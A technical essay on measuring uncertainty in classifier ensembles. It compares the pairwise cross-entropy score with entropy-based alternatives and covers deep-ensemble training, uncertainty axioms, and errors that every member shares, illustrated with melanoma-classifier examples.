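Schweighofer and colleagues are right that the averaged prediction need not be any plausible model's prediction, but it is less clear that the standard measure of total uncertainty depends on assuming that it is. They state the objection more mildly in their 2024 paper, where they say that nothing guarantees that the averaged prediction approaches the true one, even when the average is computed perfectly, but that it often works well in practice for expressive models such as neural networks.

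### Two forecasters with the same beliefs

The standard total is the mean of CE(p_i, p̄), which can be read in two ways. Schweighofer and colleagues draw the outcomes from the model in use and score them under the true model, so for them p̄ stands in for the truth. In forecasting, the truth generates the outcome, and the forecaster's *log loss* is the surprisal of that outcome under the forecast. On this reading, p_i is the possible truth and p̄ is only the forecast, so we don't have to assume that any model predicts p̄.

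Suppose that one of the clinic's two classifiers gives the true probability of melanoma at input C, and that each is equally likely to be the correct one. The expected log loss then depends on which classifier is right and on what the forecaster reports:

| True probabilities | Reports the average, (0.75, 0.25) | Reports (0.9, 0.1) | Reports (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.398 | 0.325 | 0.551 |
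| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.727 | 0.984 | 0.673 |
| Mean | 0.562 | 0.655 | 0.612 |

A forecaster who reports the averaged prediction has an expected loss of 0.562, the entropy of that prediction. If the forecaster instead picks a classifier at random and reports its prediction, the expected loss is the pairwise cross entropy, 0.633, which is the mean of 0.655 and 0.612.

The disagreement terms are differences in expected loss. A forecaster who knew which classifier was right would have an expected loss of 0.499, the mean member entropy. Reporting the average prediction instead adds 0.063, the mutual information, while picking a classifier at random adds 0.134, the pairwise KL divergence. Averaging is therefore expected to reduce the loss by 0.071 compared with picking at random, and this difference is the reverse mutual information.

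Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the first half of this result for Bayesian prediction in general. They define *regret* as the extra loss of a predictor over one that knows the true model. Under log loss, the regret that a Bayesian forecaster expects is the mutual information. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, derive both totals from the expected loss at one input, which depends on an unknown truth and a forecast. Using the averaged prediction as the forecast gives the entropy of the average, while averaging the loss over all possible choices of forecasting model gives the pairwise cross entropy. Representing the truth by the average or by each model in turn gives the same result, because the loss is linear in the true probabilities. The two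 totals therefore differ only in the forecast, which directly answers the 2023 objection.

Even if the ensemble's predicted probabilities are wrong, the log loss of the averaged prediction is at most the mean of the members' log losses for any outcome, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. At input C, averaging reduces the loss by 0.020 if the mole is melanoma and by 0.223 if it is harmless. At input B, the averaged forecast is 50/50, so its loss is 0.693 whatever the outcome, which is below the pairwise score of 1.204.

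If a system acts on the averaged prediction and is scored by log loss, the entropy of the average is the appropriate measure of total uncertainty, and the pairwise score is too high by the reverse mutual information. The pairwise score is appropriate when each request goes to a random member, or when a team will keep one member without knowing which is best. It can also help flag inputs on which members strongly contradict each other, but that doesn't show that the entropy of the average is wrong.

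Leaving out self-pairs means assuming that the forecaster's classifier is never the correct one, which raises the expected loss at input C to 0.768.

The choice of reading also matters when a single, known classifier is in use. By expected log loss, the confident classifier is riskier at input C, at 0.655 against 0.612 for the cautious one. Schweighofer and colleagues instead draw outcomes from the classifier in use and score them under the alternatives, which reverses the ranking, with 0.438 for the confident classifier and 0.829 for the cautious one. Their version depends heavily on how spread out the classifier's own prediction is, while expected log loss penalizes confidence that the other members do not share. The two classifiers' scores average 0.633 under either measure.

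All of these losses are expectations computed from the ensemble's own predictions, so both totals can be far too low if every member makes the same mistake. How well the members represent a posterior depends on how they were trained, and checking whether the predicted losses match the real ones requires labelled data.

### The gap between two means

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown object to the pairwise measures on different grounds. They compare the averaged prediction with g, the *normalised geometric mean* of the members, which is the geometric mean from the shortcut formula rescaled to sum to one. Averaging the members' logits and then applying softmax gives the same distribution. At input C, the geometric means are 0.735 and 0.2, so g is (0.786, 0.214), while the averaged prediction is (0.75, 0.25).

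They prove that the reverse mutual information has two parts:

reverse mutual information = (1/M) Σ_j KL(g, p_j) + KL(p̄, g).

The sum over members measures the members' spread around their geometric mean, much as the mutual information measures their spread around the arithmetic mean. The other part, KL(p̄, g), depends only on the two means. Alamri and his co-authors call it a "systematic gap" and do not count it as disagreement. They object that a measure containing it can rise because the two means have moved apart, even if the models are no more spread out. The pairwise KL divergence also contains this gap.

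The next table splits the pairwise KL divergence into its three parts for inputs B and C and for the two lopsided pairs, (0.5, 0.5) and (1 − e, e).

| | Input B | Input C | e = 0.001 | e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| Spread around the geometric mean | 0.511 | 0.067 | 0.316 | 0.346 |
| Gap between the means | 0 | 0.004 | 0.333 | 1.166 |
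| Pairwise KL divergence | 0.879 | 0.134 | 0.862 | 1.727 |

At input B the gap is zero because the members mirror each other, so both means are 50/50. At input C the gap is about 3% of the pairwise KL divergence, and it shrinks quickly as the members' predictions move closer together. Halving the distance between the two predictions at C, while keeping their average the same, reduces the pairwise KL divergence from 0.134 to 0.031 and the gap from 0.0037 to 0.0002. The objection therefore has almost no practical effect when members roughly agree.

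For the lopsided pairs, the gap is 39% of the pairwise KL divergence when e is 0.001 and 67% when e is 0.000001. The divergence doubles between those two values of e, and 96% of the increase comes from the gap. The increase therefore mostly reflects the logarithm of one very small probability and shouldn't be read as a doubling of disagreement.

However, the score would still have no upper limit without the gap. If two members assign 99% probability to opposite answers, the gap is zero, but the spread around the geometric mean is 1.614 and grows without limit as those probabilities approach 100%. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that the reverse mutual information is infinite only when the gap is, but the proof assumes that at least one class has positive probability under every model. The machine that always lights one colour violates this assumption, because each colour is impossible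 under one of the two plausible models.

The two means coincide when all members agree, so "systematic" seems too strong a word for the gap between them. A positive gap is a sign of lopsided disagreement, typically over an outcome to which some members assign a very low probability and others do not.

The gap also has a meaning in terms of forecasts. It is the extra log loss that someone expects from reporting the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean, if outcomes follow the ensemble's beliefs. The three possible forecasters then compare as follows:

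| Expected log loss | Input C | e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the arithmetic mean | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Reports the normalised geometric mean | 0.566 | 0.896 |
| Reports a random member | 0.633 | 1.212 |

The forecaster who picks a random member really does expect to pay for the gap, so the objection leaves the pairwise cross entropy intact as an expected loss. It counts against using the pairwise KL divergence as a pure measure of how spread out the models are. A user who is worried about this can compute the gap at almost no cost. With L(y) again standing for the mean log probability of class y,

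gap = score − H(p̄) + log Σ_y exp L(y).

Inputs where the gap makes up most of the disagreement deserve a look at the members' smallest probabilities before anyone acts on the score.

### Wimmer's axioms

Schweighofer and colleagues were partly responding to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, who had listed properties that measures of uncertainty ought to have and argued that the standard ones lack several of them. The axioms apply to a belief about the right prediction, such as a range of plausible probabilities that the machine lights green. Two of them are undemanding: no measure should be negative, and epistemic uncertainty should be zero when only one prediction is plausible. The standard and pairwise measures both satisfy these. The other four give different results:

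| Axiom | Standard measures | Pairwise measures |
|---|---|---|
| A2: total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when all predictions are equally plausible | Total only | Neither |
| A3, strict version: both rise when the belief spreads out around the same average | Epistemic only | Both, while finite |
| A4: the total rises when the belief moves towards even odds | Yes | No |
| A5: epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the belief moves without changing shape | No | No |

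The pairwise score improves on the standard total under the strict version of A3. The standard total is the entropy of the average prediction, so it does not change when the belief is spread out around the same average. The pairwise score rises because spreading out the probabilities lowers their mean logarithm.

Mutual information satisfies A3, although Wimmer and colleagues state that it does not. Spreading the belief lowers the mean member entropy, because entropy is concave, and leaves the entropy of the average unchanged, so the difference between them, which is the mutual information, must rise. A3 describes a spread that keeps the average fixed, but their example moves it from 0.7 to 0.5. Even in that example, the mutual information rises from 0.168 to 0.193.

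The pairwise score can violate A4, whereas the measure it was meant to replace, the entropy of the average, always satisfies it. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defines the move in A4 as one that takes the average straight towards the uniform distribution, which always raises the entropy of the average. For example, if two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.999 and 0.799, lowering both by 0.009 moves them towards even odds. The entropy of the average rises from 0.327 to 0.347, as A4 requires, but the pairwise score falls from 0.531 to 0.448. The score falls because one member's probability for the second class rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, which reduces surprisal by more than the move increases it elsewhere.

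The argument for A5 is that epistemic uncertainty should reflect how widely a belief is spread, not where it is centred. Wimmer and colleagues test this by taking a uniform belief over the interval from 0.45 to 0.85 and shifting it to run from 0.3 to 0.7. The width stays at 0.4, yet *Subjective Risk Decomposition* reports that the mutual information falls from 0.030 to 0.027 nats. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 and 0.04, in bits, but direct integration gives 0.043 and 0.039 bits, which agrees with the figures in nats.) The pairwise KL divergence also falls, from 0.062 to 0.055, a slightly larger relative drop, so switching to the pairwise measures does not help with A5.

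Wimmer and colleagues also criticize the mean member entropy, which is part of both totals. In experiments on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, they trained on increasing shares of the data and expected this estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to rise toward a constant. In three out of four cases it started high and fell. With little data, the term meant to represent chance therefore included some uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

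#### Axioms as choices of loss and forecaster

Alamri and his co-authors think a measure of uncertainty follows from the model and the loss its predictions incur. They therefore treat the axioms as restrictions on the choice of model and loss, not as requirements that every measure must meet.

The uneven sensitivity of log loss explains A5 well. A difference between 1% and 5% affects log loss far more than one between 50% and 54%. For a narrow belief with mean m, the mutual information is roughly the variance divided by 2m(1 − m). In the interval example, this gives 0.029 before the shift and 0.027 after it, close to the exact values. Under squared error, the measure of disagreement is the variance itself, which stays at 0.0133. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that, in general, only quadratic losses give a measure that stays the same under such shifts. With two classes, a quadratic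 loss cannot also impose an unlimited penalty for believing in an outcome that is practically impossible, so a designer has to choose between A5 and that penalty.

The explanation does not extend as easily to the other axioms. Changing the loss cannot make the standard total satisfy the strict version of A3, because under any proper loss (one that rewards honest reporting), the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the average depends only on that average. The pairwise score satisfies the axiom because its forecaster reports a random member instead, and under log loss that forecaster's expected loss rises when the members spread out.

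No strictly proper loss can satisfy A2, which requires complete ignorance to rank highest, at least when disagreement means the expected regret of the averaged forecast. One belief might be that any probability of green is equally plausible, and another that the machine always lights the same unknown colour. Both average to 50/50, but the regret is greater for the second belief because its possible probabilities of green, 0 and 1, are as far from the average as they can be. The regret is 0.693 against 0.193 under log loss, and 0.25 against 0.083 under squared error. The pairwise KL divergence ranks the two beliefs in the same order, at infinity against 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. Ranking complete ignorance highest requires a measure that is not an expected regret, and perhaps, as they suggest,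 a way of representing ignorance that does not rely on a single probability distribution over the possible predictions.

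## Training the members and reading their disagreement

An ensemble's disagreement score depends on how its members were trained, because they can only disagree about what training left free to vary. Five networks with different starting weights can produce a very different score for the same photograph than five lightly adjusted copies of one network.

### The deep-ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual way to train an ensemble of neural networks:

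1. Choose one network architecture that outputs probabilities, and a proper loss such as log loss.
2. Create M copies with different random starting weights. The suggested default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. For a new input, average the M predicted probabilities with equal weights.

A proper loss rewards accurate confidence as well as the right class. An optional step in the recipe, adversarial training, adds inputs altered slightly in a direction that raises the network's loss. It improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

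Many older ensembles used *bagging*, which trains each member on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Neural networks can reach many different solutions from different starting points, so they vary enough without bagging, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse. But logistic regression training normally ends at the same best fit from any starting point, so members would disagree only if they were trained on different resamples.

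Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the KL divergences from the members to the averaged prediction. They used this sum to find the training examples on which the networks agreed or disagreed most. The sum is M times the mutual information, so it grows with ensemble size even when the spread of predictions stays the same. It works for a single ensemble, but comparing ensembles of different sizes requires at least dividing by M.

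### Posterior samples or repeated training runs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one candidate model is correct and shifts weight towards the best candidate as evidence accumulates. An ensemble combines models, which can work better when no candidate is correct.

Suppose the clinic's two classifiers give melanoma probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for a whole class of similar moles, and the true rate is 0.75. If the classifiers start at even odds, then after 100 labelled cases, 75 of them melanomas, the posterior odds favour the one that predicts 0.6 by about 70 to 1. The Bayesian average is then about 0.604, while a plain average gives the true rate of 0.75. The posterior-weighted pairwise KL divergence has fallen from 0.134 to 0.007, although neither classifier is correct.

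Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging. They argue that retraining one architecture doesn't add new kinds of model, so a deep ensemble narrows to one hypothesis as the data grow, much as a Bayesian average does. They regard the members as points from several *basins* of the posterior, which are separate regions of parameter settings that fit the data well. Common Bayesian approximations explore one basin thoroughly, but models from the same basin often make similar predictions, so each extra model adds little to the average.

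They tested this on a small regression problem where a long simulation with 200 chains of posterior samples gave a nearly exact Bayesian answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than a standard single-basin approximation, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks improved the ensemble quickly, while drawing more samples barely improved the approximation. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the implied assumption that the ensemble replaces the posterior with equally weighted points at local best fits.

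This defence supports the averaged prediction better than it supports the pairwise score. Wilson and Izmailov are right that an accurate average does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it, but ensembles with the same average can have very different pairwise scores, as the undecided and opposed pairs did. Weighting the members equally is also a problem, because training may reach a basin more or less often than its posterior probability warrants.

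The members can also be viewed more literally, as repeated runs of a training procedure. The pairwise KL divergence, without self-pairs, then estimates how far apart the predictions of two fresh runs on the same data would be at this input. This estimate requires no prior and is useful to a company that retrains its model every month. But it describes the procedure, which can be highly repeatable even when the data are thin. *Anchored* ensembling, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe in their survey, is one way to bring the two views closer. It pulls each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior, though the result matches the posterior exactly only under restrictive conditions.

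### How much comes from the data and how much from training

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to connect the two views without treating the members as posterior samples. They began with the mutual information under an exact posterior. With n training examples and K classes, it is approximately

mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σ_k σ_k²/p_k,

where p_k is the true probability of class k at the input, and σ_k²/n is the variance in its predicted probability that comes from having only n examples. Doubling the data therefore halves the mutual information.

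The machine with red and green lights is the simplest case. If it has a fixed but unknown probability p of lighting green, the variance after n presses is about p(1 − p)/n, so the formula reduces to 1/(2n) whatever p is. After a hundred presses, the mutual information is about 0.005 nats. The pairwise KL divergence is about twice that, as usual when models nearly agree.

Measured disagreement in deep ensembles falls much more slowly, as Wimmer and colleagues found when they varied the training set size for ensembles of ten networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, going from a tenth of the data to all of it reduced the average mutual information by a factor of 2.2, where the formula implies ten. For handwritten digits the factor was 1.5. With very little data, the trend reversed. Going from 1% to 2% of CIFAR-10 raised the mutual information by 43% while the members'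 own entropy fell by 38%, so the networks became more confident before they began to agree more.

These results show that the 1/n rule doesn't reliably predict how fast a deep ensemble's score will fall. They don't refute the theorem, which concerns an exact posterior and assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that only one parameter setting represents it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that such assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

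#### Splitting the disagreement

Jain and Bates estimate the Bayesian quantity without a posterior by retraining the model on many copies of the dataset, each with random weights on the training examples. The random weights imitate the variation between datasets that someone might have collected. Jain and Bates prove that, under similar assumptions, the mutual information among the retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as n grows.

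Each retrained network depends on a reweighted dataset d and on a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let p̄_d be the average prediction over seeds for one dataset, and p̄ the average over all datasets and seeds. The mutual information then splits exactly:

mutual information = [H(p̄) − mean_d H(p̄_d)] + mean_d [H(p̄_d) − mean_s H(p_d,s)].

The bracket on the left is the *data part*, which measures how much the seed-averaged prediction changes between datasets. The rest is the *training part*, the mutual information among networks that share a dataset. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the same split for the corresponding disagreement measure under any strictly proper loss. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement contains no data part.

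Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For three of them, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets. For ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 10 networks on each of 10 reweighted datasets. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble for each task. The first two columns of numbers below are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs, and the last column is calculated from them.

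| Task | Data part ÷ training part | Deep ensemble ÷ training part | Deep ensemble as a rough share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News articles, four topics | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The deep ensemble also ranked inputs much as the training part did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. That fits CIFAR-10 well, but the ensemble captured only about half of the total uncertainty on the skin-lesion task, which had only 900 training images and is the closest of the four tasks to the clinic's problem.

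The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. The theorem assumes that the data determine a single best setting of the parameters. If training reliably found that setting, the training part would be zero, and so would the disagreement in a deep ensemble, while the Bayesian mutual information would still be positive. Logistic regression on a small dataset behaves this way. The theorem therefore justifies counting the data part as Bayesian uncertainty, but it does little to justify counting the training part, which was larger in all four tasks.

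Jain and Bates also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than extra data would. Adding members improves the forecast by averaging out random variation between runs, but it doesn't make the runs agree. The pairwise score therefore stays the same, or rises slightly if self-pairs are included.

A team can check the data part directly with pairwise KL divergences. It trains a few networks on each of several resampled datasets, then compares pairs that share a dataset with pairs that do not. If the second kind of pair differs much more, an ordinary deep ensemble is missing a lot. (Unlike the data part of the mutual information, this excess can be negative in unusual cases, when one dataset makes the runs much more erratic than another.)

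### How many members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on ImageNet:

| Members | Error rate | Log loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks achieved 88% of the reduction in log loss that ten achieved, with half the compute. Gillis and Trappenberg say that five is the common choice and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

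An ensemble large enough for a good forecast may still be too small for a reliable disagreement score. Suppose one training run in ten produces a network whose confident prediction for a certain mole contradicts the others'. Five independent runs have a 59% chance of producing no such network, and ten have a 35% chance. A 90% chance of getting at least one requires 22 runs. Including such a network hardly changes the average forecast but greatly changes the disagreement score for that mole.

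Ensemble size also affects the average value of the measures. Wimmer and colleagues compared their ten-member ensembles with every five-member ensemble they could form from the same networks. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, mutual information was 21% higher with ten members than with five. Averaged over the same subsets, the pairwise KL divergence must be exactly 12.5% higher with ten members if self-pairs are included, and is the same for both sizes if they are left out.

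Mutual information has no equally simple correction, because how much it grows with ensemble size depends on the pattern of disagreement. If nine of ten members are almost certain of one class and the tenth is almost certain of another, the mutual information is about 0.325. Half of the five-member subsets include the dissenter and have a mutual information of about 0.500. The other half have almost none, so the average is about 0.250, and ten members give 30% more than five. The pairwise measure therefore has a modest practical advantage for teams that change the size of their ensemble.

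### Cheaper substitutes and unequal weights

Training five large networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so many methods derive several members from a single run. *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass and treats each pass as a member. *Snapshot ensembles* save copies of one network at several points during training. Other designs share most of the layers, called the backbone, and give each member its own final layers.

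Dropout, snapshots and shared backbones save computation by removing sources of variation. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, dropout and snapshots mostly stay within one basin of the loss landscape. Members that share a backbone cannot disagree about what the backbone fails to detect. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also object to treating dropout as Bayesian, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and users often fix the dropout rate without tuning it to the data.

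In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member has two short lists of numbers that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs (*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, 2026). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four such members in a small network for handwritten digits. They made almost identical predictions on familiar, altered and unfamiliar inputs, whereas the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

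When members are nearly identical, the score is almost entirely their own entropy, so anyone using a substitute should check the pairwise KL divergence on inputs clearly unlike the training data. If it is close to zero there, disagreement will not raise the score on unfamiliar inputs. The problem may also occur without explicit weight sharing. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2025 work by Kirsch on large models, in which implicit weight sharing made nominally independent members behave like far fewer members.

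Unequal weights can also hide disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that optimizing the members' weights could improve the forecast further. But weights tuned for accuracy are not posterior probabilities, and they may give almost no weight to a slightly weaker member whose disagreement is the only warning at some inputs. If two members assign 99% probability to opposite answers, changing the weights from equal to 0.95 and 0.05 cuts the pairwise KL divergence from 2.25 to 0.43. A system can use tuned weights for its forecast and equal weights for its disagreement score.

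### Making members disagree on purpose

If shared training makes members too similar, an obvious remedy is to reward them for differing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four training methods that could either encourage or discourage diversity. They measured diversity as the mean member log loss minus the log loss of the averaged prediction. (If labels followed the averaged prediction, the expected value of this gap would be the reverse mutual information.)

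The effect of encouraging or discouraging diversity depended on the size of the networks. Encouraging it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Discouraging diversity hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three networks fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with moderate encouragement of diversity and 70.2% with strong encouragement.

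Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the large networks' confidence. Most of these networks' predictions are confident and correct, and members that are all confidently correct can only become more diverse if at least one of them gets worse. Suppose two members give the right answer a probability of 0.99, and training for diversity lowers one of them to 0.7. The log loss of the average rises from 0.010 to 0.168. The pairwise score rises from 0.056 to 0.605, which is close to the score of two undecided members, even though the ensemble had this input right.

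In their experiments, diversity training produced the most disagreement on inputs that an ordinary ensemble would mostly have classified correctly. These would be false alarms for anyone using the score to send doubtful cases to a doctor. The score would also depend partly on how strongly the training rewarded disagreement, which is unrelated to the mole.

Mixing architectures is a gentler approach because it need not weaken any member. Abe and colleagues assembled over 1,000 ensembles of four from a pool of existing networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, mixed ones generally did slightly better than ones with a single architecture. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though they agreed with each other more. Choosing stronger members is therefore usually a better way to improve predictions than mixing architectures. The study measured only the quality of the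 ensembles' predictions, so it doesn't show which ensembles' disagreement best identifies errors.

### Errors that all members share

Even a perfectly sampled ensemble has no access to the truth. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* makes the missing piece explicit. Let t be the true distribution of outcomes at an input. Under log loss, its decomposition is

(1/M) Σ_i CE(p_i, t) = KL(p̄, t) + mutual information + mean member entropy.

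The left-hand side measures how surprising outcomes drawn from the members' predictions would be under the true distribution t. On the right, KL(p̄, t) measures how far the averaged prediction is from t. It is the only term on that side that depends on t, so we can compute the other two from the predictions alone.

The pairwise score has the same form but replaces KL(p̄, t) with the reverse mutual information, which is the average of KL(p̄, p_j) over the members. It therefore uses the members' distance from each other to estimate their distance from the truth. This estimate is right on average if the truth is equally likely to be any one of the members, but it can fail completely if they all share an error.

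Suppose all the melanomas in the clinic's training photographs have dark pigment, and all five classifiers have learned to treat a pale mole as harmless. For a new pale mole, each gives melanoma a probability of 0.02. The table compares a case where the true probability is also 0.02 with one where it is 0.9.

| | Members right | Members wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's prediction | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.98) |
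| True probabilities | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Mean member entropy | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| **Pairwise cross entropy** | **0.098** | **0.098** |
| Distance from reality, KL(p̄, t) | 0 | 2.161 |
| Left-hand side of the decomposition | 0.098 | 2.259 |
| Expected log loss of the forecast | 0.098 | 3.523 |

Everything the clinic can compute without a diagnosis is the same in both columns. The clinic's doctor would look first at input C, which scores 0.633, and might never see the pale melanoma. Training more members with new random seeds or resampling the data would not help, because neither adds photographs that the original dataset lacks.

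In the original deep-ensemble experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which none of the available answers was correct. Disagreement was higher for letters that looked unlike any digit and lowest for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The members can also disagree when the forecast is exactly right. If the true probability of melanoma at input C is 0.75, the members' errors cancel and the forecast's distance from the true probability is zero, but the score is still 0.633.

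Varying more than the random seed can expose some shared errors. If members are trained on photographs from different hospitals, a kind of melanoma missing from one member's training data may appear in another's. Different language models may share fewer errors than five runs of one model, though overlapping training data can still give them some of the same errors. Finding the errors that remain requires labelled cases. Because each case has only one observed outcome, labels can show how far predictions are from the true probabilities only across groups of similar inputs. Results from last year's patients may also not hold for this year's.

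## Choosing between the pairwise score and its alternatives

No score computed from the members' predictions can reveal an error that all members share, but scores differ in how well they detect other errors and unfamiliar inputs. The right choice depends on which prediction the system acts on and what the score is for, though some scores are nearly interchangeable.

### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

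In their 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues start with one ideal quantity, the cross entropy from the prediction in use to the true model's prediction, and derive every score they consider from it. Nobody knows the true model, so a practical score can replace it with a single other model, the averaged prediction, or every member in turn. The prediction in use can also vary, because a system may act on one fixed model, on the averaged prediction, or on a member picked at random for each request.

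Three predictors and three stand-ins give nine combinations. The table shows the total for each combination on input C, the clinic's mole, where the classifiers predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The fixed model is the confident classifier, and the single other model is the cautious one.

| Predictor | Predictor's entropy | Total against one other model | Total against the average | Total against every member |
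|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0.325 | 0.551 | 0.398 | 0.438 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.562 | 0.612 | 0.562 | 0.633 |
| Random member | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.562 | 0.633 |

The averaged prediction and a random member have the same totals, again because cross entropy is linear in its first argument. They differ in the disagreement part, which is the total minus the predictor's entropy. When the predictor is compared with every member, this part is the reverse mutual information for the averaged prediction and the pairwise KL divergence for a random member. When the predictor is compared with the average, it is zero for the averaged prediction, which is being compared with itself, and the mutual information for a random member.

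The pairwise cross entropy is the more suitable estimate of log loss when a randomly chosen member makes the prediction, and the entropy of the average is more suitable when the members' predictions are averaged. Either score might still rank inputs better, and only experiments can show which.

A team that deploys one fixed model and keeps the others only for checking can use a *one-sided score*:

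one-sided score = (1/M) Σ_j CE(p_w, p_j) = −Σ_y p_w(y) L(y),

where p_w is the deployed model's prediction and L(y) is the members' mean log probability for class y. For the confident classifier at input C, this is 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.438.

The one-sided score can miss overconfidence in the deployed classifier. Suppose the deployed classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.99 while every alternative gives it 0.5. The score is 0.693, the same as if the deployed classifier also gave 0.5. Reversing the arguments gives −Σ_y p̄(y) log p_w(y), where p̄ is now the alternatives' average prediction. This is the deployed classifier's expected log loss if one of the alternatives is right, and here it is 2.308. Schweighofer and colleagues prefer their order because it starts from the model that actually predicts, but they do not test the reversed score for a deployed model. Both versions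 take little compute, so a team worried about an overconfident classifier should try both.

Comparing a model with only one other is a poor way to approximate the truth, but it can still be useful. Schweighofer and colleagues mention speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a large one checks it. A clinic about to replace its classifier could also compute the cross entropy from the new model to the old one and look at the highest-scoring photographs before switching.

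### The same measures under other losses

All these scores assume log loss. For any strictly proper loss, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* splits the expected loss into a generalised entropy and a Bregman divergence, a type of mismatch measure that includes the KL divergence and squared distance. Each strictly proper loss therefore has its own version of the pairwise score.

The *Brier score* is the most familiar alternative. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others. Its entropy is 1 − Σ p(y)², and its divergence is the squared distance between two predictions. The pairwise totals for inputs A, B and C are 0.50, 0.82 and 0.42, which rank the inputs in the same order as log loss does. These totals always stay below 2, so a tiny probability cannot dominate them as it can the KL divergence.

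Squared distance is symmetric, so the Brier counterparts of mutual information and reverse mutual information are equal. Pairwise disagreement is twice either one, so it ranks inputs identically. The pairwise total is therefore the standard total with the disagreement term doubled.

Kotelevskii and Panov tested whether the score should use the same loss as training. They trained ensembles of 20 networks under several losses and scored each ensemble with measures that matched its training loss and measures that didn't. The matching measures consistently did well, while some of the others did poorly. Most classifiers are trained on log loss, which is a reason to start with the measures that match it, entropy and cross entropy.

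### What the ranking metrics measure

Most comparisons of uncertainty scores report one of two numbers. The first, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies when the inputs fall into two groups, such as those predicted wrongly and those predicted correctly. It is the probability that a random input from the group that should score high outscores a random input from the other group, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

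The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots a system's accuracy when it answers only its most certain cases against the fraction of cases it answers. The area under the curve averages that accuracy over a range of fractions.

Suppose four photographs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, and the classifier is wrong on the ones scoring 0.5 and 1.1. The wrong prediction scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so the AUROC is 0.75. Keeping the one, two, three or four lowest-scoring photographs gives accuracies of 100%, 50%, 67% and 50%.

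Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring every score would leave both metrics unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a score of 0.6 predicts a loss of 0.6. Checking that requires a separate calibration test.

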